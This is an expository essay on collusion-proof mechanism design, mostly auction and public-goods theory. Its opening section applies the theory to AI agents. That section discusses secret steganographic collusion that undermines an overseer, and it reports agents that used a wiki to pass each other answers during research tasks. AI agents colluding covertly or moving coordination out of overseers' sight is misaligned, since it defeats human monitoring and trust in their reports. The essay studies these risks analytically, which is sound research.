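# Steganographic collusion among AI agents and the limits of collusion-proof mechanisms

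## Why mechanisms assume that agents act alone

Steganographic collusion occurs when agents that should act separately coordinate through messages that look innocent to anyone reading them. Economists have long studied collusion because it spoils auctions, tenders and contracts that work well as long as each participant looks after only its own interest. Cryptographers have studied steganography, the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking one so that an observer does not notice it. Both subjects apply to systems of AI agents, which exchange a great deal of text and are often assigned to check one another's work.

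A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. Auctions, voting rules and bonus schemes are all mechanisms. The *principal* is the party that sets the mechanism and wants a good outcome from it, such as a seller, a government buying a road or, where the agents are AI systems, the humans who oversee them. The principal's job is hard because each agent has a *type*, something the agent knows and the principal does not, such as its cost of doing a job or the value it puts on a good. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes insurers who claim high costs to raise the price, and people who play down how much they would benefit from a joint project to avoid paying for it. Leonid Hurwicz, a 2007 laureate, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to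 a centre, and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

### One deviator at a time

A principal who cannot see types can still try to make honesty pay. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by misreporting on its own. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, puts the condition in one line. Let vᵢ be agent i's true type, here the value it puts on each possible outcome, and let v₋ᵢ stand for the reports of everybody else. Truthful reporting by i leads to outcome a, some other report vᵢ′ leads to outcome a′, and pᵢ is what i pays. Then for every agent, every possible lie and every set of reports by the others:

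vᵢ(a) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(a′) − pᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)

The left side of the inequality is what the agent gets from telling the truth, net of its payment, and the right side is what it gets from lying. The two sides can be equal, so the agent may do just as well by lying.

The revelation principle shows that studying only mechanisms in which agents report their types truthfully is not very restrictive. Suppose that in some indirect mechanism each agent has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The principal can then build a new mechanism that takes each agent's reported type and plays that agent's strategy for it, so no agent has a reason to misreport its type.

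The term v₋ᵢ is the same on both sides of the inequality. The comparison is therefore between two situations in which one agent changes its report and all the others stay put. The same holds for the weaker notion of equilibrium that the Royal Swedish Academy describes, where each participant's message is its best one given the messages of the rest. Two agents i and j who change their reports together need a separate condition. Writing u for an agent's net gain, and keeping everyone else's reports the same throughout, it is:

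uᵢ(vᵢ, vⱼ) + uⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ′, vⱼ′) + uⱼ(vᵢ′, vⱼ′)

This does not follow from the first inequality, because incentive compatibility limits how much i can gain from changing its own report, but not how much i can gain from a change in j's report.

The second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, shows the gap clearly. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If winners paid their own bids, bidders would bid less than the item was worth to them, and if winners paid nothing, everyone would overstate its value. Under Vickrey's rule, a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

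Suppose Anna values the item at 100, Bruno at 80 and Clara at 50. If all three bid honestly, Anna wins, pays 80 and is 20 better off. She cannot improve on this alone, since any bid above 80 leaves the price at 80 and any lower bid loses her the item. Bruno or Clara could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for an item worth 80 to Bruno or 50 to Clara.

Now let Bruno bid zero. The price falls to Clara's 50, and Anna is 50 better off where she had been 20 better off. Bruno has what he had before, which is nothing, so his false bid was no worse for him than his honest one. Between them the pair has gained 30, and Anna can hand over any part of it. Here they split it evenly:

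| | Price | Anna's gain | Bruno's gain | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bids honestly | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Bruno bids zero | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Bruno bids zero, Anna pays him 15 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The whole 30 comes out of the seller's pocket, and the auction is still incentive compatible in the exact sense of the definition.

The rule that makes the auction truthful also makes it vulnerable to collusion. Anna's price must not depend on her own bid, or she could manipulate it. It must then depend on somebody else's bid or on nobody's, and if it depends on Bruno's, she may gain by paying him to change his bid. Goldberg and Hartline (2004) prove in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* that, where each agent's type is a single number, the only mechanisms in which no pair can gain by lying and sharing the proceeds are those that offer every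 agent a take-it-or-leave-it price that no bid can influence. A seller who knows little about the bidders has to guess that price, and may guess badly. Goldberg and Hartline also remark that most work on truthful mechanisms, back to Vickrey's own, assumes that agents do not collude. Their theorem largely explains why, since dropping that assumption altogether leaves the principal with very few mechanisms to choose from.

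### Coalitions and side contracts

Anna and Bruno form a *coalition*, a group of agents that choose their reports or actions jointly. Their deal, in which he bids zero and she pays him 15, is a *side contract*, an agreement that agents make outside the mechanism on what to report and how to share the gain. A mechanism is *collusion-proof* if no coalition gains by any side contract it could make. Not every side contract is feasible, since Bruno may not know what the item is worth to Anna, and no court will force her to pay him afterwards. Economists call such obstacles the *transaction cost of collusion*, and they model the bargaining over a side contract as a separate game.

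Definitions of resistance to collusion differ in how much they allow the coalition to do. The test in Goldberg and Hartline's theorem adds up the coalition's gains, which in effect lets members pay one another freely. An older and weaker test, group strategyproofness, rules out only joint lies that help some member and hurt none. It assumes that members who gain never compensate those who lose. The second-price auction fails even this test, because Bruno's zero bid helps Anna and costs him nothing. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, set a more demanding standard by treating the colluders as a single bidder whose members can share information, swap items and pay one another. They show that in auctions of several identical items under Vickrey's pricing, such colluders bid either their true value or zero. Bidders outside the coalition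 lose nothing, which suggests that the seller may be the only party with a reason to object.

*Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) shows that a coalition of bidders, called a ring, profits only if it includes the two bidders with the highest values. If Anna had recruited only Clara, the price would have stayed at Bruno's 80. With all three in the ring and no minimum price, the item would go for nothing, and the ring would have 80 more to share than under honest bidding. Auctioneers usually respond by setting a minimum price. With a minimum of 70, Anna and Bruno would have only 10 to divide.

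Graham and Marshall also describe how a ring can find out which member should win by holding what is in effect its own second-price auction. An outside banker pays each member a fixed sum beforehand and collects sealed reports of their values. The member with the highest report bids for the ring, and the others bid zero or stay away. If the ring wins, that member pays the banker the difference between the second-highest report within the ring and the price at the main auction, if that difference is positive. Anna would pay 50 to the auctioneer and 30 to the banker. The total of 80 is what she would pay under honest bidding, so she has no reason to understate her value to the ring. The members' profit comes from the fixed sums, which on average equal what the banker collects.

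In the simplest form of collusion, a rival of the would-be winner underbids, but bidders who would lose under honest bidding can collude too. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example with two spectrum licences and three bidders. A large bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for one alone, while two small bidders each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. Under a generalised Vickrey rule, each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others. If everyone bids honestly, the large bidder wins. If one small bidder overbids alone and wins, it pays $1.5 billion for a licence it values at $0.5 billion. But if both small bidders bid $2 billion, both win and pay zero, because removing either one would leave the remaining bidders no better off by their stated values. The example depends on the large bidder wanting only the complete pair.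 If it valued the licences separately at $1 billion each, this collusion would no longer be profitable.

Such cases matter more if bidders often collude, and there is some evidence that they do. Graham and Marshall interviewed ring members and auctioneers, and they cite a retired auctioneer who in 40 years had never attended an auction without a ring of colluding bidders. That is an anecdote from one trade, but it fits their observation that rings try to stay hidden. Members make insincere bids against one another early on so that they appear to the auctioneer to be competing.

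### Letters that a warden reads

Sham bids conceal that a ring exists, but its members still need a channel through which to reach their agreement. A principal might therefore cut off the agents' private channels and read everything they send on the one that remains. In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a situation in which that precaution may not be enough. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, call this situation the canonical thought experiment for covert communication.

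Two accomplices sit in widely separated cells and can exchange letters only through trustees who work for the warden. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape, so he allows the letters only if he can read everything in them. He doesn't forbid them because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept his terms because they cannot coordinate without letters. They must therefore hide their plan in letters that look innocent to him, and they also need a way to tell which letters are genuine.

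Ordinary encryption would not help the prisoners, because the warden would see that a page of cipher was hiding something and stop it. They have to conceal the existence of the message as well as its content, so they need *covertext*, the ordinary letters among which a hidden message must pass unnoticed. Cryptographers can measure how well a message is hidden by how hard it is to tell letters that contain one from ordinary letters.

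In a system of AI agents, the warden's role belongs to the *overseer*, the human or AI system that reads the agents' messages and looks for misconduct. *Secret collusion* is collusion in which the agents hide their communication from the overseer. Rose and colleagues have in mind agents that steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight without any of this showing in the transcript of their conversation. The warden's dilemma carries over fairly well, because a principal who employs several agents on one task usually needs them to talk. The comparison with the prisoners carries over less easily, because Simmons's prisoners already know each other and want to escape, whereas it takes evidence to establish that two AI agents share an aim or a way of signalling.

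### Collusion and shared error

Two agents can make the same false report without colluding, because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

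Some of the effects look like a conspiracy, although these models had not agreed on anything. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Voting does not fix this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

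Shared error does not violate any incentive condition. Each model may be reporting exactly what its own processing yields, and a perfectly incentive compatible mechanism would collect the same mistake from all of them. Two copies of a model will also repeat a common misconception without communicating or having anything to gain, whereas a side contract needs some way of reaching agreement. Shared error calls for more varied models or an independent source of truth, while collusion calls for changes to the payoffs or the communication channel. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Economists have seen pricing algorithms learn collusive strategies from repeated play without exchanging messages, so blocking communication would not have stopped them.

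It is hard to tell coordination from resemblance even when agents write in the open. In mid-2026 thousands of AI agents, which described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research tasks, used a small German wiki as a message board to pass each other answers. In the preprint *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether different agents edited the same pages close together in time more often than chance would produce. The first run gave a strongly positive result, but only because the program had kept just the pairs of edits by different agents before counting, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as coordination. After the correction, edits close together tended to come from the same agent, and this statistic gave no sign of coordination between agents. Yet the agents were coordinating, and by a count of typical phrases, 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the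 total, carried messages from one agent to another.

Murtuza could count those messages because the agents had written them in plain words. If the agents had hidden them, an overseer would have had only a misleading pattern of behaviour to go on, and mechanisms whose guarantees cover one deviating agent at a time. How much of such a guarantee still holds when agents can agree through messages that the overseer cannot recognise?

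## Side contracts and the collusion-proofness principle

Rules that give each agent a reason to be honest when acting alone offer little protection against agents who know each other's types and can make any agreement. Green and Laffont (1979) proved this in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* for *Groves mechanisms*, a family of rules for deciding whether to carry out a public project. Each agent reports what the project is worth to it, using a negative number if the project would hurt it, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more. If it does, each agent receives the sum of the others' reports, adjusted by an amount its own report cannot change. An agent's own value plus this sum equals the project's reported value to the group, so the agent wants the project exactly when the group benefits and has no reason to lie.

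Green and Laffont give an example in which a project is worth −3, 1 and 1 to three people. In the version of the mechanism they use, an agent pays only if its own report changes the decision, and it pays what the change costs the others. Honest reports add up to −1, so the project is rejected. A supporter who tried to get it approved alone would have to report at least 2, and would then pay 2 for something worth 1. But if both supporters report 3, the project goes ahead and neither pays, because removing either one's report leaves a total of zero, which is still enough for approval. Each supporter gains 1, and the opponent loses 3.

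As in Vickrey's auction, a coalition can exploit the payment that keeps each agent honest, because a member who adds 1 to its report adds 1 to what its partner receives. The adjustment can cancel some of this gain, but Green and Laffont prove that no adjustment cancels all of it. No mechanism that always takes the efficient decision can make honesty the best policy for every coalition as well as every individual. This impossibility holds even if the mechanism only has to deter coalitions of one size, whether pairs, triples or any larger size. A principal that knows exactly which agents have joined forces can avoid the problem by treating each coalition as a single agent, but a principal facing secret collusion does not know which agents are colluding.

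The supporters in the example take a risk, because if the opponent had reported −5, they would each have paid 2 for a project worth 1. Green and Laffont found that in a large population, the gain per member from such a gamble shrinks towards zero for coalitions that are small relative to the whole, but this is little help to a principal with two or three agents.

These results assume a strong coalition, whose members know each other's values and can hold one another to the plan. In the survey *Collusion et information asymétrique*, Laffont (1997) observes that such models never clearly explain why the principal cannot use the agents' method of learning each other's types. If the agents have no such method, they have to ask one another, and each can lie to its partner just as it can lie to the principal.

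### Checking one report against another

Agents who know something about each other can also be easier to control. Two builders working on the same hillside probably face similar costs, so one builder's report is evidence about the other's. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) identified the conditions under which a seller can use such information to design an auction that earns as much, on average, as the seller would earn if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The seller then reaches the *first best*, an outcome as good as full knowledge would allow, and leaves the bidders no *rent*, the profit that an agent makes from its private information.

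Suppose a principal needs two jobs done, one by each of two agents. Each agent's cost is 1 or 2 with equal chances, and the two costs are equal with probability 0.8. A principal who could not compare reports would have to offer each agent 2 to be sure of getting the work done, which would cost 4 in total and leave a low-cost agent a rent of 1. Instead, the principal pays each agent the cost it reports, adds 0.5 if the two reports match and deducts 2 if they differ. An honest agent whose partner is also honest expects

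0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0

on top of its cost, so it is just willing to take part. A low-cost agent that reports 2 gains 1 on the price but will now usually disagree with its partner, so it expects

1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.5

Lying alone does not pay, and the principal spends only 3 on average, which is what the work really costs. But if both agents always report 2, their reports always match:

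| | Low-cost agent's gain | High-cost agent's gain | Principal's average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check, both honest | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fixed price of 2 each | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cross-check, both always report 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

When agents collude, the principal does worse than if it had never compared their reports. An agent that expects its partner to report 2 does best by reporting 2 itself, and a low-cost agent that reported 1 instead would lose 2. The false reports are therefore an equilibrium of the same mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. The agents only have to settle on the equilibrium that pays them more, which they can do without telling each other their costs, paying each other or enforcing anything.

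The bonus and deduction both grow as the agents' costs become less correlated. If costs are equal with probability q, the smallest bonus that keeps an agent acting alone honest while honest agents break even is (1 − q)/(2q − 1), and the deduction must be 1 more than the bonus. The deduction equals what a low-cost agent gains when both agents always report 2.

| Probability that costs are equal | Smallest bonus | Deduction | Principal's spending if both always report 2 |
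|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 4.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.51 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 53 |

At exactly 0.5 the costs are independent, so one report is no evidence about the other, no bonus works, and the principal must go back to spending 4. At 0.51 it can in theory spend 3, if it is willing to promise rewards and threaten penalties many times larger than the value of the work. Laffont's survey treats this jump as a puzzle, along with the implication that a principal can best exploit agents who know each other well, since one would expect such agents to be the best at colluding.

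Economists have other doubts about the cross-check. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that it works in almost every case only under a restrictive assumption about which beliefs agents might hold. Meng, Tian and Yang (2017), in *Two-agent collusion-proof implementation with correlation and arbitrage*, list further objections, including that it fails if agents dislike risk or cannot pay large penalties. These objections limit what the cross-check can achieve, but collusion lets agents use it against the principal.

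### A bargain between agents who cannot read each other's minds

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort worked out what a principal should do when agents can collude but don't know each other's types. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997) dealt with independent types, in a firm whose two divisions make complementary parts. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998, published in *Econometrica* in 2000) extended the method to correlated types. In it, a government decides how much of a public good to provide and how to tax the two agents who will benefit from it. Each agent values the good either highly or a little. A high-value agent is tempted to understate its value to lower its tax, just as a low-cost supplier is tempted to overstate its cost.

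The game runs as follows:

1. Each agent learns its own type and nothing more about its partner's than the probabilities imply.
2. The principal offers a mechanism. If either agent turns it down, both get nothing.
3. A third party, who knows neither agent's type, offers the agents a side contract.
4. Each agent accepts or refuses. If either refuses, the agents play the principal's mechanism separately. If both accept, they report their types to the third party, who tells them what to report to the principal.
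5. The agents send their reports, the principal carries out the decision and collects the taxes, and the agents make any side payments.

A side contract consists of a rule φ(θ₁, θ₂), which turns the types the agents disclose to the third party into reports to the principal, and a pair of side payments, y₁ and y₂. The payments must satisfy y₁ + y₂ = 0 for every combination of types, since the third party has no money of its own. The third party chooses the rule and the payments to maximize the agents' combined expected gain. Like the principal, it must make it worthwhile for each agent to tell it the truth, and must give each type of agent at least as much, in expectation, as that type would get by refusing the side contract.

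This third party does not have to exist. Laffont and Martimort use it to avoid modelling bargaining between the agents, where an offer could reveal the proposer's type. Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, points out that a well-meaning third party can achieve anything that direct bargaining could, so the model gives an upper limit on what collusion can do. For the same reason, the model assumes that agents keep a side contract they have accepted, although no court would enforce it. The only transaction cost of collusion left in the model is the agents' ignorance of each other's types.

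The agents collude only after each has agreed to take part in the principal's mechanism, so they cannot jointly threaten to stay out of it. They also sign the side contract after learning their types, so an agent can refuse a deal that is bad for its own type, even if the deal would have looked attractive before it learned that type.

### Why the principal can ignore side contracts in its search

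Under the *collusion-proofness principle*, any outcome a principal can achieve when agents collude can also be achieved with a mechanism to which the third party's best response is the null side contract, in which agents report truthfully and pay each other nothing. The principal can therefore limit its search for the best mechanism to mechanisms of this kind. It doesn't have to work out the third party's best side contract, and the reports that would result, for every mechanism it might offer.

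The proof resembles that of the revelation principle. Suppose the principal offers a mechanism G and the third party responds with its best side contract, S. The agents tell the third party their types, S turns these into false reports and side payments, and G turns the reports into an outcome. The principal could run this sequence itself by offering a new mechanism that takes the agents' true types, applies S to them, feeds the resulting reports into G and adds the side payments to the taxes. Each agent would get the same outcome and the same net payment as before.

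The third party cannot improve on this new mechanism. If some further side contract S′ raised the agents' combined gain, the third party could have offered S and S′ as a single contract when the principal first offered G. The agents would have accepted, since they already preferred S to refusing. But then S would not have been the third party's best response to G, which contradicts the starting assumption.

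In the example of the two jobs, the third party's plan is for both agents always to report 2, and each then receives 2.5. Writing that plan into the rules gives a mechanism that pays each agent 2.5 whatever it reports. The agents then have nothing left to collude about, and the principal is as well off as when they colluded. But the principal can now see what it is actually offering, and that paying each agent 2 would also get the work done. Collusion can still harm the principal even though the principle holds, because a principal that can no longer rely on the cross-check spends 4 instead of the 3 it had hoped to spend.

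Laffont and Martimort prove the principle for what they call *weak* collusion-proofness. The weak version assumes that an agent's refusal of a side contract doesn't change its partner's beliefs, although the partner might in fact infer something about the agent's type and play differently afterwards. It also requires only that accepting the null contract and reporting honestly is one equilibrium, and there may be others. For small positive correlations, Laffont and Martimort show that no type of agent can do better by refusing the null contract to signal something about itself. Their best mechanism has two further equilibria, in each of which one agent always claims a low value, but the agents' combined expected gain is the same as under honesty.

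The principal can also ask agents only about their types, not about their side contract. If it asked about the contract, the third party would tell the agents how to lie about that too, the principal would adjust its questions, and so on indefinitely. Laffont and Martimort stop this regress at the point most favourable to the colluding agents.

### What the coalition constraints add

With the principle in hand, the principal's problem is an ordinary one with more constraints. Write u_HL for the net gain of a high-value agent whose partner has a low value, u_LH for the partner's gain, and u_HH and u_LL for each agent's gain when both have high or both have low values. Let x_HL and x_LL be the amounts of the good that the government provides when the reports are mixed and when both are low, let Δ be the difference between a high and a low value per unit, and let p_HH, p_HL and p_LL be the probabilities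 of each combination, with p_HL covering one of the two mixed orderings. A high-value agent acting alone reports honestly if

p_HH·u_HH + p_HL·u_HL ≥ p_HH·(u_LH + Δ·x_HL) + p_HL·(u_LL + Δ·x_LL)

The left side is the agent's expected payoff from reporting honestly, and the right side is its expected payoff from claiming a low value. Both are averages over the partner's type, which the agent doesn't know. The principal can make u_LH very negative and balance that with a large reward elsewhere, which is how a cross-check deters lying without leaving the agent any rent.

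A coalition of two high-value agents prefers the truth to claiming that one of them has a low value if

2·u_HH ≥ u_HL + u_LH + Δ·x_HL

Here the probabilities have disappeared. The third party chooses the reports after both agents have disclosed their types, so it can steer them away from any combination that carries a penalty and towards any that carries a reward. Large penalties and rewards that balance on average no longer balance for the coalition. For a mixed pair that considers claiming two low values, the condition is

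u_HL + u_LH ≥ 2·u_LL + Δ·x_LL − ε·(p_HH/p_HL)·Δ·(x_LL − x_HL)

The last term is there because the agents don't know each other's types. The number ε lies between 0 and 1 and can be positive only if a high-value agent is indifferent between honesty and lying on its own. It measures how much the third party must give up to get such an agent to tell the truth. If the government provides at least as much for a mixed pair as for two low-value agents, as it normally would, the term makes the condition harder to meet. The principal then does best with ε at zero, and the coalition behaves as if its members could see each other's types.

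### When preventing collusion is free and when it is not

In the example of the two jobs, the work is the same whatever the agents report, so a coalition cares only about the principal's total payment and will send whichever pair of reports brings the most. A collusion-proof mechanism must therefore pay the same total, T, for every pair. If it treats the agents alike, each receives T/2 when the reports match. Let s be what an agent that reports 2 receives when its partner reports 1, so that the partner gets T − s. An honest low-cost agent must expect at least as much as a dishonest one:

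0.8·(T/2) + 0.2·(T − s) ≥ 0.8·s + 0.2·(T/2)

This simplifies to s ≤ T/2. A high-cost agent will take part only if 0.8·(T/2) + 0.2·s ≥ 2, and since s is at most T/2, T must be at least 4. The best collusion-proof mechanism thus costs 4, the same as paying each agent a fixed price of 2. It costs 4 for every other degree of correlation too, including none. The principal therefore loses nothing by guarding against collusion when the agents' costs are independent, because it would have spent 4 anyway, but it loses the whole saving from the cross-check when they are correlated.

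Laffont and Martimort find the same pattern in their richer setting. With independent types, preventing collusion costs the principal nothing beyond what the agents' private information already costs it. An agent then learns nothing from its own type about what its partner will report, so the principal can shift payments between combinations of reports without changing what any agent expects to pay. These shifts are enough to meet the coalition constraints, though they may require treating the agents differently. A principal that must offer both agents the same terms has less room to make them.

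With weakly correlated types, the coalition constraints bind. High-value agents now keep a rent, and to limit it the government provides less of the good than it would if it knew their values, except when both values are high. For a mixed pair, the amount satisfies

c′(x_HL) = v_H + v_L − [λ/(1 + λ)]·Δ·[p_HH/(2p_HL)]·[1 + p_HL/(p_HL + ρ)]

where c′ is the cost of one more unit, v_H and v_L are the two agents' values for it, λ is the economic cost of raising public money through taxes, and ρ = p_HH·p_LL − p_HL² measures the correlation. In the first best the cost of the last unit would equal v_H + v_L, so everything after the minus sign is distortion. If all four combinations of types are equally likely, ρ is zero and the product of the last two brackets is 1, exactly as it would be without collusion. If matching types become more common, with p_HH and p_LL at 0.3 and p_HL at 0.2, the product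 rises to 1.35. A stronger link between the agents now hurts the principal, and the sudden jump that puzzled Laffont has gone, since a tiny correlation causes only a tiny change.

### Agents who are almost certain to match

Near perfect correlation, the principal almost reaches the first best, so it does not do steadily worse as the agents become more alike. It achieves this by refusing to go ahead when the reports differ. Honest agents' reports rarely differ, so the refusals waste little. They also make x_HL smaller than x_LL in the condition for mixed pairs, so the last term of that condition now helps the principal, and the ratio p_HH/p_HL makes that term very large.

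The example of the two jobs shows why. Suppose the agents' costs are equal with probability 0.98. Laffont and Martimort's design, adapted to this case, pays each agent 2 if the reports match, whichever cost they report. If the reports differ, the principal cancels both jobs, pays nothing to the agent that reported 2 and fines the other agent 48. A high-cost agent breaks even. An honest low-cost agent expects 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 48 = 0.02, the same as it would expect from reporting 2. The principal spends 2.96 on average, close to the 3 that the work would cost a principal who knew the agents' costs, but neither job gets done 2% of the time.

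A mixed pair gains 49 by colluding, because the two agents together earn 1 if both report 2 and lose 48 if they report honestly. But the third party can only identify mixed pairs by asking the agents their costs. A low-cost agent that claims a cost of 2 will nearly always have a low-cost partner. The third party then mistakes them for a mixed pair and has both report 2, and the liar earns 1 on a job that the principal would otherwise have cancelled. This raises the expected gain from lying by 0.98 × 1. Collusion is worth 49 to a mixed pair, but the opportunity arises only 2% of the time, so it gives the third party an expected 0.98 with which to reward honesty. The two amounts are equal, so the principal can make the plan fail by changing the payments slightly.

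The agents could also agree to always report 2, which requires no disclosure. To block that, the principal can pay slightly less than 2 for matching reports, give a high-cost agent a bonus when reports differ so that it still breaks even on average, and reduce the fine. If both agents always report 2, a high-cost agent never receives the bonus, so it loses a little and refuses the side contract. Its partner cannot compensate it, because every low-cost agent would claim a high cost to collect the compensation.

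A principal that uses this defence and wants to stay near the first best has to rely on agents turning down a profitable conspiracy over a tiny loss. Paying 0.0001 less for matching reports adds about 0.005 to a low-cost agent's rent, but paying 0.01 less adds almost 0.5. The defence also depends on when agents sign the side contract, because an agent that committed before learning its cost would expect to gain from the plan and would accept it.

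It depends even more on the agents' inability to verify each other's types. If the third party could check them, it would rescue every mixed pair without paying anyone to be honest. Laffont and Martimort show that the government would then do best to provide the same amount for a mixed pair as for two low-value agents, so it would make much less use of their reports. Laffont's survey compares the limiting case to dealing with a single agent who has all the information and cares about the two agents' total gain.

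Few principals could fine an agent 48 over a job that costs at most 2. Jeon studies agents with *limited liability*, who can walk away before doing the work and so never take a loss. The principal cannot reach the first best with such agents even when they don't collude. Jeon finds that collusion costs the principal nothing more, whether the agents' costs are positively or negatively correlated, although under strong positive correlation this requires two low costs to be more likely than one particular mixed combination. The reason is again that colluding on behalf of mixed pairs would make a low-cost agent more tempted to lie to the third party, which would have to spend more on keeping it honest than the collusion brings in.

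Resale helps the agents. Meng and colleagues find that when buyers can resell goods to each other as well as coordinate their reports, a principal facing almost perfectly correlated buyers no longer comes close to the first best. They also find that preventing collusion is sometimes free if the correlation is strongly negative, but never if it is positive or weakly negative. Like Laffont and Martimort, they assume only two agents, and much of the cost comes from that assumption. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) shows that with three or more agents, a principal can usually prevent collusion at no cost even when types are correlated.

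## Mechanisms that withstand collusion, and what they require

A principal can protect itself from collusion by making its payoff the same whatever the agents report. Che and Kim describe this as selling the firm to the coalition. The agents together owe the principal a fixed amount, or deliver a good for a fixed price, and keep whatever is left. In Che and Kim's example, a buyer needs one good from either of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer values the good at more than 2, so it always wants to buy.

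In a second-price auction for this contract, the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid. If both suppliers bid honestly, the buyer pays the higher of the two costs, which is 2/3 on average. If they collude, they first hold a private auction in which each offers the other a payment for standing aside. The supplier with the higher offer then bids its true cost in the buyer's auction and the other bids 1, so the buyer always pays 1.

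Che and Kim keep the bidding but change who pays whom. The lower bidder still does the job, but the buyer now pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, who pays the winner its bid. The loser is like a prime contractor that subcontracts the work and gains or loses the difference. In the only equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3, so the cheaper supplier always wins. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the auctions compare as follows:

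| | Buyer pays | Cheaper supplier's profit | Other supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, honest bids | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second-price auction, collusion | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| New auction, bids of 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

In the new auction, the pair's joint profit is always 2/3 minus the cost of whichever supplier does the job. False bids cannot raise the 2/3 and can only shift the job to the more expensive supplier. A supplier with cost θ expects to earn (1 − θ)²/2, the same as in the second-price auction without collusion, so it is just as willing to take part. The buyer could also pay a consortium of the two suppliers 2/3 and let it decide who does the work.

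### When the coalition wants a different outcome

In that example, the buyer and the suppliers all want the cheaper supplier to do the job. But a principal often prefers an outcome that wastes some value because it leaves the agents less rent. Pavlov (2008), in *Auction design in the presence of collusion*, considers a seller with one item and two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without collusion, the seller earns the most, 5/12 on average, by keeping the item if both values are below 1/2 and otherwise selling it to the bidder with the higher value.

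Che and Kim's method turns this sale into what can be called a fee auction. Each bidder pays the seller 5/24 at the start, then bids or stays out. The higher bidder gets the item, and each bidder pays their bid to the other, so the seller always receives 5/12. A bidder with value θ above 1/2 bids θ²/2 + 1/8, and one with a lower value stays out.

Once the bidders have paid their fees, they have a reason to collude, because the seller keeps the item when both values are low and they would rather have it. If they always took it, its average value to them would rise from 7/12 to 8/12. But they would also have to arrange matters so that neither lied to the other about its value:

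| | Follow the seller's rule | Always take the item |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the item to the bidders | 7/12 | 8/12 |
| Fees paid to the seller | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Left for the bidders to share | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Rent that keeps both bidders honest | 2/12 | 4/12 |

A bidder that understates its value under the seller's rule risks getting nothing. If the pair always took the item, such a bidder would still sometimes win it, so the coalition would have to pay more to keep bidders honest. Always taking the item adds 1/12 in value but 2/12 in rent, so the coalition cannot afford it.

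Che and Kim show that the same thing happens in general. Let S be the total expected value that some plan creates for everyone, including the principal, and let R(S) be the smallest rent that keeps the agents honest under it. A principal facing agents who act alone can keep S − R(S), so it chooses the plan that makes this difference as large as possible. Call the result V. If the agents owe the principal V whatever they do, a coalition that switches to another plan has S − V to share and needs at least R(S). It can afford the switch only if

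S − V ≥ R(S), which is the same as S − R(S) ≥ V.

But V is the maximum of S − R(S), so no other plan can do better. The coalition's organiser faces the same problem as the principal, with the principal's payoff already deducted.

The coalition in Laffont and Martimort's models maximises its members' total gain. Che and Kim's result also covers coalitions that favour one member, trade goods afterwards or borrow from outsiders, as long as they break even on average. Collusion may still occur, but it doesn't reduce the principal's payoff.

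### What the agents have to bear

Because the principal's payoff no longer varies, the agents carry all the risk. A supplier with a cost of 1 never wins Che and Kim's auction, but it gains or loses up to 1/6 depending on its rival's bid, with an average of zero. In a second-price auction it would get zero for certain. If it were even slightly risk-averse, it would refuse to participate, and the buyer would have to pay more than 2/3 to persuade it to do so. The principal does not have to be risk-neutral, and a risk-averse one has an extra reason to use the method.

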